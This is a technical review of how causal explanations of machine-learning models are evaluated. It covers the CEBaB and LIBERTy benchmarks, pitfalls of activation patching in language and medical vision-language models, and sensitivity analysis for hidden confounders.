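These results are now mainly of historical interest, because in 2023 Gat and colleagues reported much lower errors on CEBaB for edits written by language models. A small T5 model trained on CEBaB's human-written edits had an average error of 0.24, compared with 0.28 for ChatGPT when it saw a few examples and 0.29 when it saw none. This suggests that methods score better on CEBaB partly by writing edits the way its crowdworkers did.

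### Texts generated from a known causal model

*Generating Synthetic Text Data to Evaluate Causal Inference Methods* (Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze, 2021) used generated text to compare four ways of estimating causal effects from text. Toker and colleagues applied the idea to explanations in LIBERTy, published in January 2026. They wrote a causal graph for each dataset and an equation for each concept, then produced pairs of texts.

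1. Draw the random inputs. These are a noise value for each concept, a template that sets the structure of the text, and a persona with details such as hobbies.
2. Compute the concepts from the equations, and have GPT-4o write a text that expresses them. GPT-4o runs at temperature zero, which is meant to make it return the same text whenever it gets the same prompt.
3. Set one concept to a new value and recompute every concept that depends on it, keeping all the random inputs fixed.
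4. Have GPT-4o write the second text from the new values.

In the CV dataset, for example, the equation for education is

$$\text{education} = \text{round}\big(0.4 \times (\text{race} + \text{age} + \text{gender}) + \text{noise}\big)$$

Each concept has a numerical code, and the result is limited to values from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate). For a 40-year-old Hispanic woman, the codes for race, age and gender are 1, 1 and 0. With a noise value of 0.35, the sum is 1.15, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. Changing the gender code to 1 raises the sum to 1.55, which rounds to 2, so the second text describes a man with a master's degree. The equations don't have to be true of real applicants, because the benchmark measures effects on f.

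| Dataset | Text | What the explained model predicts | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview with a nurse | No violence, verbal violence or physical violence | 1,317 |
| Disease detection | Post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 932 |
| CV screening | Personal statement | One of three levels of applicant quality | 998 |

The tests covered five models. DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen 2.5 were trained on the generated texts, while Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o only received instructions. The eight explanation methods were edits by a language model, five kinds of matching, LEACE, which erases a concept from the model's internal representation, and ConceptSHAP, which assigns Shapley values to concepts.

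Toker and colleagues used two measures: the effect error and a score based on the order-faithfulness criterion of Gat and colleagues. For the score, they took two concept changes at a time and checked whether the explanation matches the reference effects on which change raises the probability of each class more. A score of 1 means the order is always right.

The table shows the averages alongside Gat and colleagues' earlier results on CEBaB. Errors are comparable only within a column, because the texts and explained models differ between columns.

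| Method | Error on CEBaB | Error on LIBERTy | Correct ordering on LIBERTy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits by a language model, without examples | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Matching with an encoder fine-tuned to predict the label | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concepts | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching with a general sentence encoder | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Random matching | 0.54 | not tested | not tested |

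Edits did best on CEBaB but worse than every kind of matching on LIBERTy. Matching with a fine-tuned encoder did best on LIBERTy but was barely better than random matching on CEBaB.

### Why the ranking reversed

Toker and colleagues attribute the edits' failure to a difference in the reference texts. Human editors change one concept in place, which language models imitate well, whereas an intervention in LIBERTy also changes whatever the concept influences. In one published pair, changing a nurse's gender from male to female also moved the nurse from the psychiatric department to intensive care, while an edit to the gender alone would have left the department unchanged.

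If f responds to both gender and department, the two benchmarks have different correct answers. CEBaB's reference is the direct effect of a concept, with the other three concepts held fixed, while LIBERTy's is the total effect. A perfect estimate of the direct effect would score poorly on LIBERTy when much of the total effect is mediated by other concepts.

This cannot be the whole explanation. In the disease dataset, five of the seven symptoms influence no other symptom, so their direct and total effects are the same. Yet the edits did worst there, with an error of 0.67 and an ordering score of 0.36. They did better on the interviews (0.47 and 0.58), where more of the concepts influence one another.

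Changing the prompt made little difference. On the CV dataset, Toker and colleagues tried four prompts with the three trained models, and the average errors ranged from 0.54 to 0.59. Matching with the fine-tuned encoder had an average error of 0.28 on the same models. Toker and colleagues describe the prompt that lists confounders and mediators as the best, but a prompt called "Fix All" had a lower error in their results. Despite its name, that prompt, as printed, allows other concepts to change where necessary.

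A change of writer may also have contributed to the error. GPT-4o wrote the original texts and Gemini 1.5 Pro edited them, so an edit could change the style as well as the concept. Matched pairs avoid this problem because GPT-4o wrote both texts. Rewriting each edit back to the concept's original value, as in RATE, would help show how much of the error comes from the change of writer.

The reference texts contain off-target changes too. In one CV pair, only one concept changed, the applicant's socioeconomic status, which went from low to medium. But GPT-4o also added "opportunities to lead teams" to the second version, which could easily affect a hiring model. Toker and colleagues count such additions as part of the effect because GPT-4o is part of their generating process. However, an editor who changed only the socioeconomic status could not be expected to add the same detail. Such additions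 matter less for average effects if they are as likely to raise the model's output as to lower it.

Some ordering scores are also suspiciously low. With Llama 3.1 as the explained model, the edits scored only 0.10 on the disease dataset, although random guessing would score about 0.5 if there were no ties. Ties may explain the low score. If two edits leave the output unchanged, the method estimates equal effects, which the measure counts as wrong whenever the reference effects differ.

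The success of the fine-tuned encoder is also hard to explain. Toker and colleagues suggest that training on the task produces more meaningful matches. But an encoder trained to predict the label may represent two texts as similar because they lead to similar predictions, which is a poor reason to match them. In the review scorer A + 2B, a review with bad food and good service scores 2. Improving the food would raise the score to 3, but a review with good food and bad service scores 1, which is just as close to 2. Using that review as the match would give an effect of −1 instead of 1. This could explain the poor result on CEBaB, but it makes the good result on LIBERTy more surprising.

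The encoder's advantage also depended on which model it explained. The encoder was a DeBERTa model, and its average error was 0.16 when it explained another DeBERTa model trained for the same task, but 0.48 when it explained GPT-4o. When GPT-4o screened CVs, the edits had a lower error (0.43) than matching with the encoder (0.50). A method's average score on either benchmark may therefore be unreliable for predicting how well it will explain a new model.

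### What the scores reveal about hidden confounders

Neither benchmark was designed to test hidden confounding. LIBERTy labels every concept, gives each one its own noise term, and draws the persona and template separately from the concepts, so its generating process has no unrecorded common cause. Confounding becomes hidden only if an experimenter withholds labels from the explanation methods.

CEBaB's original reviews are real, so they may contain hidden confounders that nobody planned. For instance, reviews that praise the food may also mention high prices, which have no label but could affect f. This would increase the error of methods that compare different reviews. But the benchmark gives only the total error, so we cannot tell how much comes from prices and how much from other causes, such as a poor match.

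Gao and Chen came closer to a direct test by hiding some of CEBaB's concept labels. However, hiding a label also removes information that helps predict the output for each review, so the error can rise even if the hidden concept is unrelated to the one under study.

Researchers could use LIBERTy's disease dataset to distinguish this loss of information from confounding. Migraine makes both light sensitivity and dizziness more likely. According to the published equations, about 49% of patients with light sensitivity are also dizzy, compared with 20% of patients without it. The following test is a proposal based on those equations.

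1. Withhold the labels for dizziness and for the disease itself, since adjusting for the disease would remove the confounding. Ask each method for the effect of light sensitivity on f.
2. Generate a second dataset in which dizziness is just as common overall (about 34% of patients) but independent of everything else. Withhold the same labels and use the same f.
3. Compute reference effects for both datasets, and compare each method's average signed error. Both datasets lack the same labels, but only in the first does dizziness confound the effect of light sensitivity.
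4. Repeat the test with stronger and weaker links between the two symptoms, and with more data. The bias should grow with the imbalance in dizziness and should not shrink as the sample grows.

The test would also need to confirm that f responds to dizziness, since otherwise there would be no bias to detect. It should include both methods that use only the labels and methods that read the text, where dizziness is still visible. For edits, it would check whether the language model leaves the dizziness unchanged when the prompt doesn't mention it.

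### Later benchmarks

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) ran the closest of the later tests in *ICON decomposition*. They generated small images from a known causal graph and trained 90 networks on them. Only 15 of 100 concepts influenced the networks' internal representations, but many of the others were correlated with those 15. They intervened on the graph to measure how much of the variation in each layer each concept accounted for.

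The paper's own method, ICON, divides the variation in a layer among the labelled concepts and the outcome. When several of them could account for the same variation, ICON attributes it to the strongest. In the last layer before the output, ICON's error was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for the best alternative. For the output itself, a standard regression measure called partial R² did slightly better, with an error of 0.14 compared with ICON's 0.15.

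In another experiment, Rane and colleagues tested confounding directly by keeping the model fixed and changing only the data used to explain it. They used a skin cancer classifier trained on images without a certain microscope artefact. They inserted the artefact into the test images so that its correlation with melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. A linear probe, which measures how well a concept can be predicted from a layer, attributed up to 12% of the total importance to the artefact. ICON attributed less than 1% to it in the last two layers.

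However, both the artefact and melanoma had labels in this experiment, so the confounding was not hidden. In the simulated images, one true signal had no label, but the two confounders were among the labelled concepts.

ICON also reports how much of the variation the labelled concepts leave unexplained, which may help an analyst notice that a concept is missing. But this sign can weaken as confounding gets worse, because the labelled concepts then appear to explain more of the missing concept's effect. If only food has a label, a linear decomposition of the review scorer's output leaves 35% of the variance unexplained, and the estimated effect of food is too high by 1.2. If service were good in 95% of the reviews with good food and 5% of the others, the unexplained share would fall to 9%, while the bias would rise to 1.8.

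*Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty Aware* (2023) uses another test with an incomplete list of concepts. The listed concepts are combinations of colours that occur with both labels, so a good method should give them no importance. The test can detect whether a method gives importance to useless concepts, but not whether it attributes a missing concept's effect to a useful listed one.

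*CausalProfiler* (Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues, 2025) could help create a direct test. It generates random causal models, hides a chosen share of the variables and computes the true effects. Users can choose whether the assumptions needed for identification hold. However, the tool tests estimates of effects between variables, not explanations of a trained model.

*CAFÉ* (2025) measures effects on a trained model to check whether "machine unlearning" has removed a feature's influence. To obtain reference effects on benchmark networks, it generates two versions of each case with the same noise and runs the same model on both. It also examines how errors in the causal graph affect its method, which matters here because omitting a confounder is one such error.

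*Text and Causal Inference* (2020), a review of methods that use text to remove confounding, warns that researchers testing their own methods may unintentionally choose confounders that those methods can recover. It recommends competitions in which one group generates the data and other groups estimate the effects without knowing how the data were generated. In a competition for explanation methods, the organisers could withhold the label of a confounder in some datasets and of an unrelated concept in others, without telling the contestants which.

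## Interventions inside the network

Benchmarks such as CEBaB and LIBERTy compare a model's outputs for different texts without examining how the model computes them. An analyst with access to the model's weights can also study which of its internal components produced a prediction, as is done in mechanistic interpretability. These components may be single neurons, whole layers, or attention heads, which are small units that copy information from one position in the text to another.

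### Active components that do nothing

Suppose a neural network computes the review score A + 2B. One of its components switches on whenever a review describes good food, but no later layer uses it. Reviews that switch it on score 2.6 on average, compared with 0.4 for the others, because the text affects both the component and the score. If we ranked components by how well their activity predicts the score, this one would be near the top, even though switching it off would not change the score.

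The confounder here is the input. The analyst has a record of it but cannot adjust for it, because the component is either always on or always off for any given text, so the two states cannot be compared on the same text.

Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, prove a proposition about this problem for medical vision-language models, which answer questions about medical images. In one failure that they study, an X-ray clearly shows pneumonia, but the accompanying text mentions that the patient has no cough, and the model answers that there is no pneumonia. A head could be active whenever this happens without causing it. For instance, an ambiguous image might make many heads more active and also make a wrong answer more likely. For a head's activity a and the output Y, the proposition says that

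$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid a = x] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(a = x)] + \text{confounding bias}$$

Zhu and colleagues argue that adjustment can't remove the bias, because nobody can measure everything in an input that affects both the head and the answer.

### Activation patching

Researchers avoid the problem by setting the component's state themselves, usually with activation patching. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the method with a language model that can output the locations of famous landmarks.

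1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the state of one component.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's state with the saved one.
3. Let the later layers compute the output as usual, and compare it with the output for the same prompt without the replacement.

If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the component matters for recalling where a landmark is.

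Patching removes the confounding because the Colosseum prompt no longer determines the component's state. Everything else the later layers receive from the prompt is the same in both runs, so only the replaced state can explain a difference. In the review network, patching the unused component would correctly show no effect.

However, the saved state may carry several facts about the other prompt. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, for example, differ in country, age and shape as well as in city. Zhu and colleagues limit this problem by pairing each prompt that contains misleading text with the same image and question without that text. They copy internal states from the run without the misleading text, which they call clean, into the run with it, and prove that this swap cuts the link between the unmeasured features of the input and the component.

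### Measured results for the medical models

Zhu and colleagues first swapped the states of one layer at a time, near the position of the answer, and measured how far each swap moved the model's preference back towards the correct answer. If the misleading text raises the wrong answer's advantage in log-probability from −2 to 1, and the swap lowers it to −1, the distance from the clean value falls from 3 to 1, so the layer's score is 2. A high score near the end of the network is weak evidence of the cause, because copying the complete final state from the clean run would restore the clean answer whatever had gone wrong.

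They then removed single heads in the layers that seemed to sustain the failure by scaling the heads' outputs to nearly zero. They selected heads whose removal weakened the effect of the misleading text but did little harm to performance on ordinary questions. For each of two models, the table gives the share of questions from VQA-RAD, a radiology dataset, on which the model followed the misleading text.

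| Model | Position of the misleading text | All heads | Random heads removed | Selected heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hulu-Med 4B | Before the question | 44.6% | 40.8% | 14.4% |
| Hulu-Med 4B | Just before the answer | 98.2% | 98.7% | 70.3% |
| InternVL3.5 4B | Before the question | 21.7% | 24.0% | 7.4% |
| InternVL3.5 4B | Just before the answer | 60.6% | 77.7% | 19.4% |

For Hulu-Med, the selection contained six of the model's 1,152 heads. Removing the same number of random heads helped little and sometimes made things worse, so the selected heads do influence the failure. The comparison does not show how much confounding would have distorted a ranking of heads by activity, because the researchers did not also remove the most active heads.

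In the second failure, the model gives a definite diagnosis although a black mask covers the relevant part of the image. Removing six other heads from Hulu-Med raised the share of "unknown" answers from 37.9% to 65.2% on another dataset, SLAKE. It also lowered accuracy on unmasked images from 100% to 90.7%, although Zhu and colleagues describe the side effects of their interventions as minimal. Accuracy started at 100% because they kept only questions that the model had answered correctly. Removing heads to counter misleading text lowered accuracy less, by 3.6 percentage points.

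Removing a head is a different intervention from swapping in its clean state. Zhu and colleagues point out that any fixed value removes the confounding. However, the size of the effect depends on the value. Suppose a head adds 5 to the wrong answer's advantage when the misleading text is present and 3 when it is absent. Swapping in the clean state lowers the advantage by 2, the part due to the misleading text, while removing the head lowers it by 5.

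### Effects that depend on other components

Even without confounding, a component may not have a single effect. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of patching that researchers often treat as interchangeable. Both use a clean prompt and a corrupted one that lacks the information the task requires.

- Noising runs the clean prompt and gives one component its corrupted state. The effect is the resulting loss in the output.
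- Denoising runs the corrupted prompt and gives one component its clean state. The effect is the resulting gain.

Suppose a component M and the rest of the network, R, each equal 1 for the clean prompt and 0 for the corrupted one.

| Output | Loss from noising M | Gain from denoising M | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if either M or R is 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | −1 |
| 1 only if both are 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | +1 |

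In the first row, R serves as a backup for M, so noising makes M look useless. In the second, M needs R, so denoising does. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the two estimates always differ by such an interaction:

$$\text{noising effect} = \text{denoising effect} + \text{interaction}$$

The interaction is how much M's effect changes when the rest of the network switches from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. No confounder is involved, because the experimenter sets M's state in both experiments. Both experiments measure M's effect correctly, but with the rest of the network running on different prompts.

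They demonstrated the problem in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 heads. The task is to end a sentence with the right name. For example, the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should be "Mary". The score is how much higher the model's logit is for "Mary" than for "John". Logits are the raw scores from which the model computes probabilities. An earlier study had identified 26 of the heads as the circuit, or set of components, that carries out this task.

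Head 9 in layer 9 copies the correct name to the output. Over 1,000 pairs of prompts, its average denoising effect was 2.575, the largest of any head. The interaction was −2.281, so its noising effect was only 0.294, which ranked twelfth. Denoising misses other heads. Nine heads that help to detect the repeated name all ranked in the top 26 by noising, but only one did by denoising. These heads contribute almost nothing unless other heads are also working on the clean prompt.

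Effects measured one head at a time also do not predict the effect of changing several heads together. Giving the 26 circuit heads their corrupted states lowered the score by 4.75, while doing this to all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help the model when the circuit is intact but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is disabled.

The interaction shrinks when the two prompts are very similar, and it disappears if the later layers respond linearly over the range of states involved. On a grammar task whose prompts differed in one word, noising and denoising ranked the heads of GPT-2 small almost identically (rank correlation 0.996). On the names task, the correlation fell to 0.509 when the corrupted prompts used unrelated names, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting the interaction instead of trying to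 eliminate it, because its sign can show whether a head has a backup or depends on other heads.

### Combinations that the experiment never tries

An analyst who measures heads separately may also want to predict what happens when two of them change. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show why separate measurements may not be enough. Suppose head A feeds head B, and B simply copies A unless the experimenter sets it. Both states, a and b, are normally 0. Two hypotheses about the output are

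$$Y_1 = a + b \qquad \text{and} \qquad Y_2 = a + b + 5a(b-a)$$

If the experimenter sets A to 1, B also becomes 1, and both formulas give 2. If the experimenter sets only B to 1, both give 1. No experiment that patches one head at a time can distinguish the formulas, because a(b − a) is zero in every state such an experiment reaches. But if A is 1 and the experimenter holds B at 0, the first formula gives 1 and the second gives −4. With A at 1, raising B from 0 to 1 therefore adds 1 under the first formula and 6 under the second.

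Identification fails here even though there is no hidden confounder, because the experimenter didn't produce some combinations of states that they could have produced. In this idealised setting, where each head depends linearly on earlier heads and the hypotheses are polynomials of degree three or less, patching one head at a time leaves 30.0% of the hypothesis space's dimensions undetermined for two heads and 71.4% for five.

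In 185 runs on real networks (GPT-2 small and two Qwen models), patching one component at a time could in principle distinguish every pair of cubic hypotheses, though some only weakly. In 171 of these runs, the interaction that the connection predicted showed up more than ten times as strongly, in mean square, when the researchers patched both components together.

Kadu and colleagues propose running the missing combinations. If u and v are replacement states for A and B, and 0 stands for their normal states, the quantity to compute is

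$$T = Y(u,v) - Y(u,0) - Y(0,v) + Y(0,0)$$

T is zero if B's effect is the same after A has changed. The second hypothesis above gives 2 − (−4) − 1 + 0 = 5.

For pairs of heads from the names circuit in GPT-2 small, the typical size of T was only 2.62% of the second head's usual effect in the median run. The largest value within a run had a median of 17.4%. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts met both of its criteria for a small T. However, the planned comparison with heads outside the circuit was inconclusive, so the researchers still call the result exploratory.

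This is compatible with the large interaction found for head 9 in layer 9. Kadu and colleagues changed one earlier head and set the later head's output themselves, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues changed the whole prompt, which also changed all the other components.

### States that normal inputs never produce

An experiment can also put the network into a state that no real input would cause. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is hard to avoid when an experimenter replaces some coordinates of a state and keeps the others. Suppose all natural states lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). Taking the first coordinate from the state (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre. The same can happen when the natural states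 form almost any other shape.

Grant and colleagues also found such a shift in practice for three common methods, including one that replaces a state along a single average direction. The shift is harmless if it has no effect on the later layers, but it can mislead if it activates a pathway the network does not normally use.

Makelov and colleagues found a case of this. Researchers often search for a direction in a component's state that represents a concept, then patch only along that direction. The direction they find may mix two others. One, which Makelov and colleagues call disconnected, differs between the prompts but has no effect on the output, like the unused food component in the review network. The other is dormant, meaning it could change the output but has the same value for both prompts.

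Suppose the first coordinate of a state is disconnected and the second is dormant. Prompt 1 gives the state (1, 0), prompt 2 gives (−1, 0), and the output depends only on the second coordinate. The experimenter patches from prompt 1 into prompt 2 along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The two states differ by √2 along v, so the patched state is

$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2} \times \frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1)$$

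The second coordinate is now 1, although it was 0 for both prompts, and the output changes. The experimenter might wrongly conclude from this that the network represents the concept along the diagonal. Replacing the whole state would give (1, 0) and leave the output unchanged, which is one way to detect the illusion in this example.

In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues found a direction of this kind in a layer that contributes very little to the names task. Patching along it made the layer appear to encode the position of a name. They also found a direction that did represent that position, in the network's main channel between layers, and confirmed its role by checking how other components used it. Patching can therefore identify a direction that the network uses, but a change in the output is not enough to show that it has done so.

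The patch changed the output, and repeating the experiment would give the same result, so the illusion is not confounding either. The mistake is to infer that the network uses the same path when nobody intervenes.

Removing a head, as Zhu and colleagues did, carries a similar risk, because the head's output may never be close to zero on real inputs. Their results validly describe what removal does, but they are weaker evidence of what those heads do in normal use.

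### An audit of stated assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that researchers should state the assumptions behind their interventions. For activation patching, they list three: the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, patching does not activate dormant pathways, and the output score captures the behaviour of interest. The backup heads in GPT-2 can violate the first, and the illusory direction violates the second.

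An audit of ten papers found none with a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed such assumptions in part, and four did not state any. In eight, the researchers relied wholly or partly on a performance measure, such as how much of the model's behaviour a circuit reproduces, instead of arguing that they had identified the cause.

The sample is small and Lin and Liu chose the papers by hand, so the counts can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. A wider check of 30 papers also found no such section, but this result adds little because the two coders worked from titles, abstracts and basic publication details. An abstract would rarely show whether the main text has a section on assumptions.

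The coders also often disagreed. They gave the same answer about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions for 57% of the papers. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement. Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but unclear coding rules could also cause such disagreement. The number of papers that relied on a performance measure was 19 or 26, depending on how the disagreements were resolved.

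The case for disclosure does not depend on these counts, since a reader cannot judge a causal claim without knowing its assumptions. Lin and Liu propose five rules:

1. Say in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or reports an association.
2. For a causal claim, name the strategy that identifies the effect.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons and evidence for each.
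4. For each main assumption, provide a test, an analysis of what happens if it is false, or a description of the evidence that would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

They acknowledge the objection that such sections could become boilerplate and ask reviewers to look for substantive tests. The rules would not apply to researchers who describe a model's internals without making causal claims.

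### Matching the claim to the evidence

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how researchers word their conclusions. It distinguishes three levels of evidence, using a model's refusal to answer harmful requests as an example.

| Level | Evidence | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | An internal state predicts refusal | Refusal can be read from this state |
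| Intervention | Changing the state changes how often the model refuses | Changing this state affects refusal on the tested prompts |
| Counterfactual | Knowledge of what would have happened for one particular prompt | This change would have made the model refuse that prompt |

An internal state may predict refusal only because an earlier layer represents something else that affects both the state and the refusal. Intervening on the state rules this out, but it doesn't show that the state is the only mechanism, or that the result applies to new kinds of prompts. Joshi and colleagues note that patching can show a component is sufficient to change the output without showing that it is necessary. For example, restoring the component with a backup in the earlier table is enough to produce the output, but the model still produces the output without it.

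A pilot study examined 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. It attributed the gap to unsettled terminology, not to unreliable findings. For example, "encodes" may imply causation to one reader and only correlation to another.

Another check is to apply the same method to an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scanning study in which uncorrected statistics seemed to show a dead fish responding to human emotions. In one demonstration, a simple classifier could partly predict the sentiment of film reviews from the internal states of a language model with random weights. The paper recommends comparing explanations of a trained network with those of randomised versions, and cites evidence that some causal methods also produce plausible explanations for random networks.

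### Certified interventional fidelity

The remaining uncertainty is statistical, because researchers can test only a limited number of prompts and interventions. They often check results as they come in and stop when the results look convincing. An ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes a sample size chosen in advance, so stopping this way can make a result look more certain than it is.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, addresses this problem. The researcher first states which inputs and interventions the claim covers, and defines a score between 0 and 1. The method then computes a new interval $C_n$ after each test n, such that the true average score θ satisfies

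$$P(\theta \in C_n \text{ for every } n) \geq 0.95$$

The researcher can therefore look at the results or stop at any time. A weighted version also lets the researcher concentrate on suspected failures without changing the average that the interval describes.

Asiaee applied the method to circuits for the names task in GPT-2 small. The score was the share of the clean behaviour restored by giving the circuit's heads their clean states during a run on a corrupted prompt. A circuit of 13 heads averaged 0.972, and 357 tests were enough to certify that its average was at least 0.95. A circuit of three heads averaged 0.964 and also passed, after 840 tests. The guarantee applies to both, so we can't use it to determine which, if either, is the mechanism the network uses.

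The result also depends on the chosen interventions. In another experiment, Asiaee tested whether an image classifier with half of the units in one layer removed still behaved like the original when both received the same internal changes. The two agreed in 99.0% of cases when each remaining unit's state had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in only 68.9% when the chance was 50%.

Asiaee states that the method solves a problem of estimation, not identification. It does not guarantee that the score measures the right thing or that the proposed explanation matches the network's causal structure. It could certify a large average effect of patching the illusory direction that Makelov and colleagues found, even though the network doesn't normally use that direction to produce its answer.

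## How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Running more tests narrows Asiaee's intervals but does not reduce the bias from a hidden confounder. An analyst who cannot remove the bias can still do a sensitivity analysis. The analyst calculates how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion, then judges whether a confounder that strong is plausible.

The omitted variable formula gives the bias as the confounder's impact times its imbalance, but both numbers depend on the confounder's units. They are hard to guess for something like writing quality, which has no natural scale. Cinelli and Hazlett therefore express the confounder's strength as two shares of variation.

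### The robustness value

Suppose an analyst estimates a concept's effect with a linear regression. Let $R_C^2$ be the share of the variation in the concept that the hidden confounder explains, after accounting for the recorded concepts. Let $R_Y^2$ be the share of the variation in the output that it explains, after accounting for the recorded concepts and the one under study. Then

$$|\text{bias}| = \text{SE} \times \sqrt{\text{df}} \times \sqrt{\frac{R_Y^2\, R_C^2}{1 - R_C^2}}$$

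SE is the standard error of the estimated effect, and df is the degrees of freedom, the number of cases minus the number of fitted coefficients. The robustness value, RV, is the share at which a confounder that explains equally much of the concept and the output would reduce the estimate to zero:

$$RV = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{f^4 + 4f^2} - f^2\right), \qquad f = \frac{|t|}{\sqrt{\text{df}}}$$

Here f is a number, not the explained model, and t is the estimate divided by its standard error. With t = 4 and 400 degrees of freedom, f is 4/20 = 0.2, and RV is about 0.18. A hidden concept that explained 18% of the remaining variation in both the concept and the output could account for the whole estimate. About 10% would be enough to make the estimate insignificant at the 5% level.

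*Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) explains that if a confounder's association with either the treatment or the outcome is below the robustness value, its association with the other must be above that value to reduce the estimate to zero. In this example, any of the following combinations would reduce the estimate to zero.

| Share of the output explained | Share of the concept explained |
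|---|---|
| 5% | 44% |
| 18% | 18% |
| 50% | 7.4% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

Cinelli and Hazlett treat the last row as an extreme scenario because a patient's recovery or a voter's opinion always depends partly on chance. An explained model's output depends only on its input, apart from any randomness in the model, so whatever the recorded concepts leave unexplained must come from other properties of the input or from a poor choice of regression formula. The bias formula covers all of these if we treat their combined contribution to the output as one confounder. That confounder explains 100% of the remaining variation by definition, so the last row is the normal case for an explained model, and the relevant threshold is 3.8%, not 18%.

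When the sample is large, even a weak hidden confounder could explain away an estimate with a high t-statistic. With t = 4 and 40,000 degrees of freedom, the robustness value is only 2%. Researchers studying an AI model can often get a sample that large by running the model on more inputs.

An estimate that survives the test for zero can still be inaccurate. In the review scorer A + 2B with only food labelled, the estimated effect of food is 2.2 and the robustness value is 72%. Service explains all the remaining variation in the score and 36% of the variation in food. It would have to explain 65% of the variation in food to reduce the estimate to zero, so the analyst could correctly conclude that good food raises the score. But the estimate is more than double the true effect. Cinelli and Hazlett's formula also works for smaller reductions if we multiply f by the proportional reduction that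 would matter. To halve the estimate, a confounder that explains all the remaining variation in the score needs to explain only 32% of the variation in food, less than the 36% that service explains.

### Recorded concepts as a yardstick

Whether a robustness value of 18% is high depends on what the analyst knows about the data. Cinelli and Hazlett reject any universal threshold and suggest comparing the hidden confounder with a recorded variable instead.

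Their example is a survey of refugees from Darfur, Sudan. People physically injured in attacks on their villages scored 0.097 higher on a 0-to-1 index of support for peace. The robustness value was 13.9%. Within a village, the attacks were mostly indiscriminate, except that militias targeted women for sexual violence, so gender was probably the best predictor of who was harmed. A confounder as strong as gender would explain at most 12% of the remaining variation in attitudes and 1% of that in injury. Adjusting for it would reduce the estimate to 77% of its original size. Adjusting for a confounder three times as strong would reduce it to 32%, which would no longer be statistically significant.

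The comparison can mislead even when the analyst is right about the confounder's relative strength. Cinelli and Hazlett simulated a treatment with no effect and two independent, equally strong confounders, one recorded and one hidden. Adjusting for the recorded one gave an estimated effect of 0.5. If an analyst then corrects for a hidden confounder as strong as the recorded one appears in the data, the estimate falls only to 0.31, which wrongly suggests that the treatment has an effect.

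This error has two causes. First, the recorded confounder explains a third of the treatment's total variation, while the hidden one explains half of what is left after accounting for the recorded one. Second, both confounders raise the treatment, so among cases with the same treatment, a high value of one tends to go with a low value of the other. This makes the recorded confounder look only half as influential on the outcome as it is. Cinelli and Hazlett's bounds correct for both problems and give the right answer, zero. Free software for R and Stata computes these bounds. Its tutorial, *sensemakr*, by Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett, warns that the informal comparison can greatly understate the bias.

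A variable can also seem unimportant because another carries nearly the same information. If a dataset of birds labels both wing colour and back colour, for example, dropping either one changes little. Veitch and Zaveri (2020), in *Sense and Sensitivity Analysis*, recommend dropping such variables as a group. Their method plots the combinations of confounder strengths that would produce a given bias, and it works with any machine-learning model of the recorded data. In a study of blood pressure medication, they found that a hidden confounder as influential as age could account for the whole estimated benefit. No other recorded variable or group was that influential.

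An analyst can make a result look robust by choosing a weak yardstick. In *Calibrated sensitivity models*, McClean, Branson and Kennedy (2024) acknowledge that their method can be abused this way and ask researchers to justify their choice. Even a carefully chosen yardstick rests on an assumption about what is missing. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) notes that there is no inherent reason why bias from recorded variables should indicate the size of the bias from unrecorded ones. In explanation problems, the annotators probably labelled the concepts they considered important, which makes a stronger missing concept less likely. But a model can rely on something that people would not think to label, such as the scanner used for an X-ray.

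### Ranking the recorded confounders

Knowing which recorded variables cause the most confounding helps in choosing a yardstick. Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues (2026) measure this with Shapley values in *ConfoundingSHAP*. For each set of recorded variables, they take the effect estimate adjusted for that set alone, subtract the estimate adjusted for all the variables, and treat the difference as the remaining bias. They then use the Shapley formula to divide the total bias of the unadjusted comparison among the variables.

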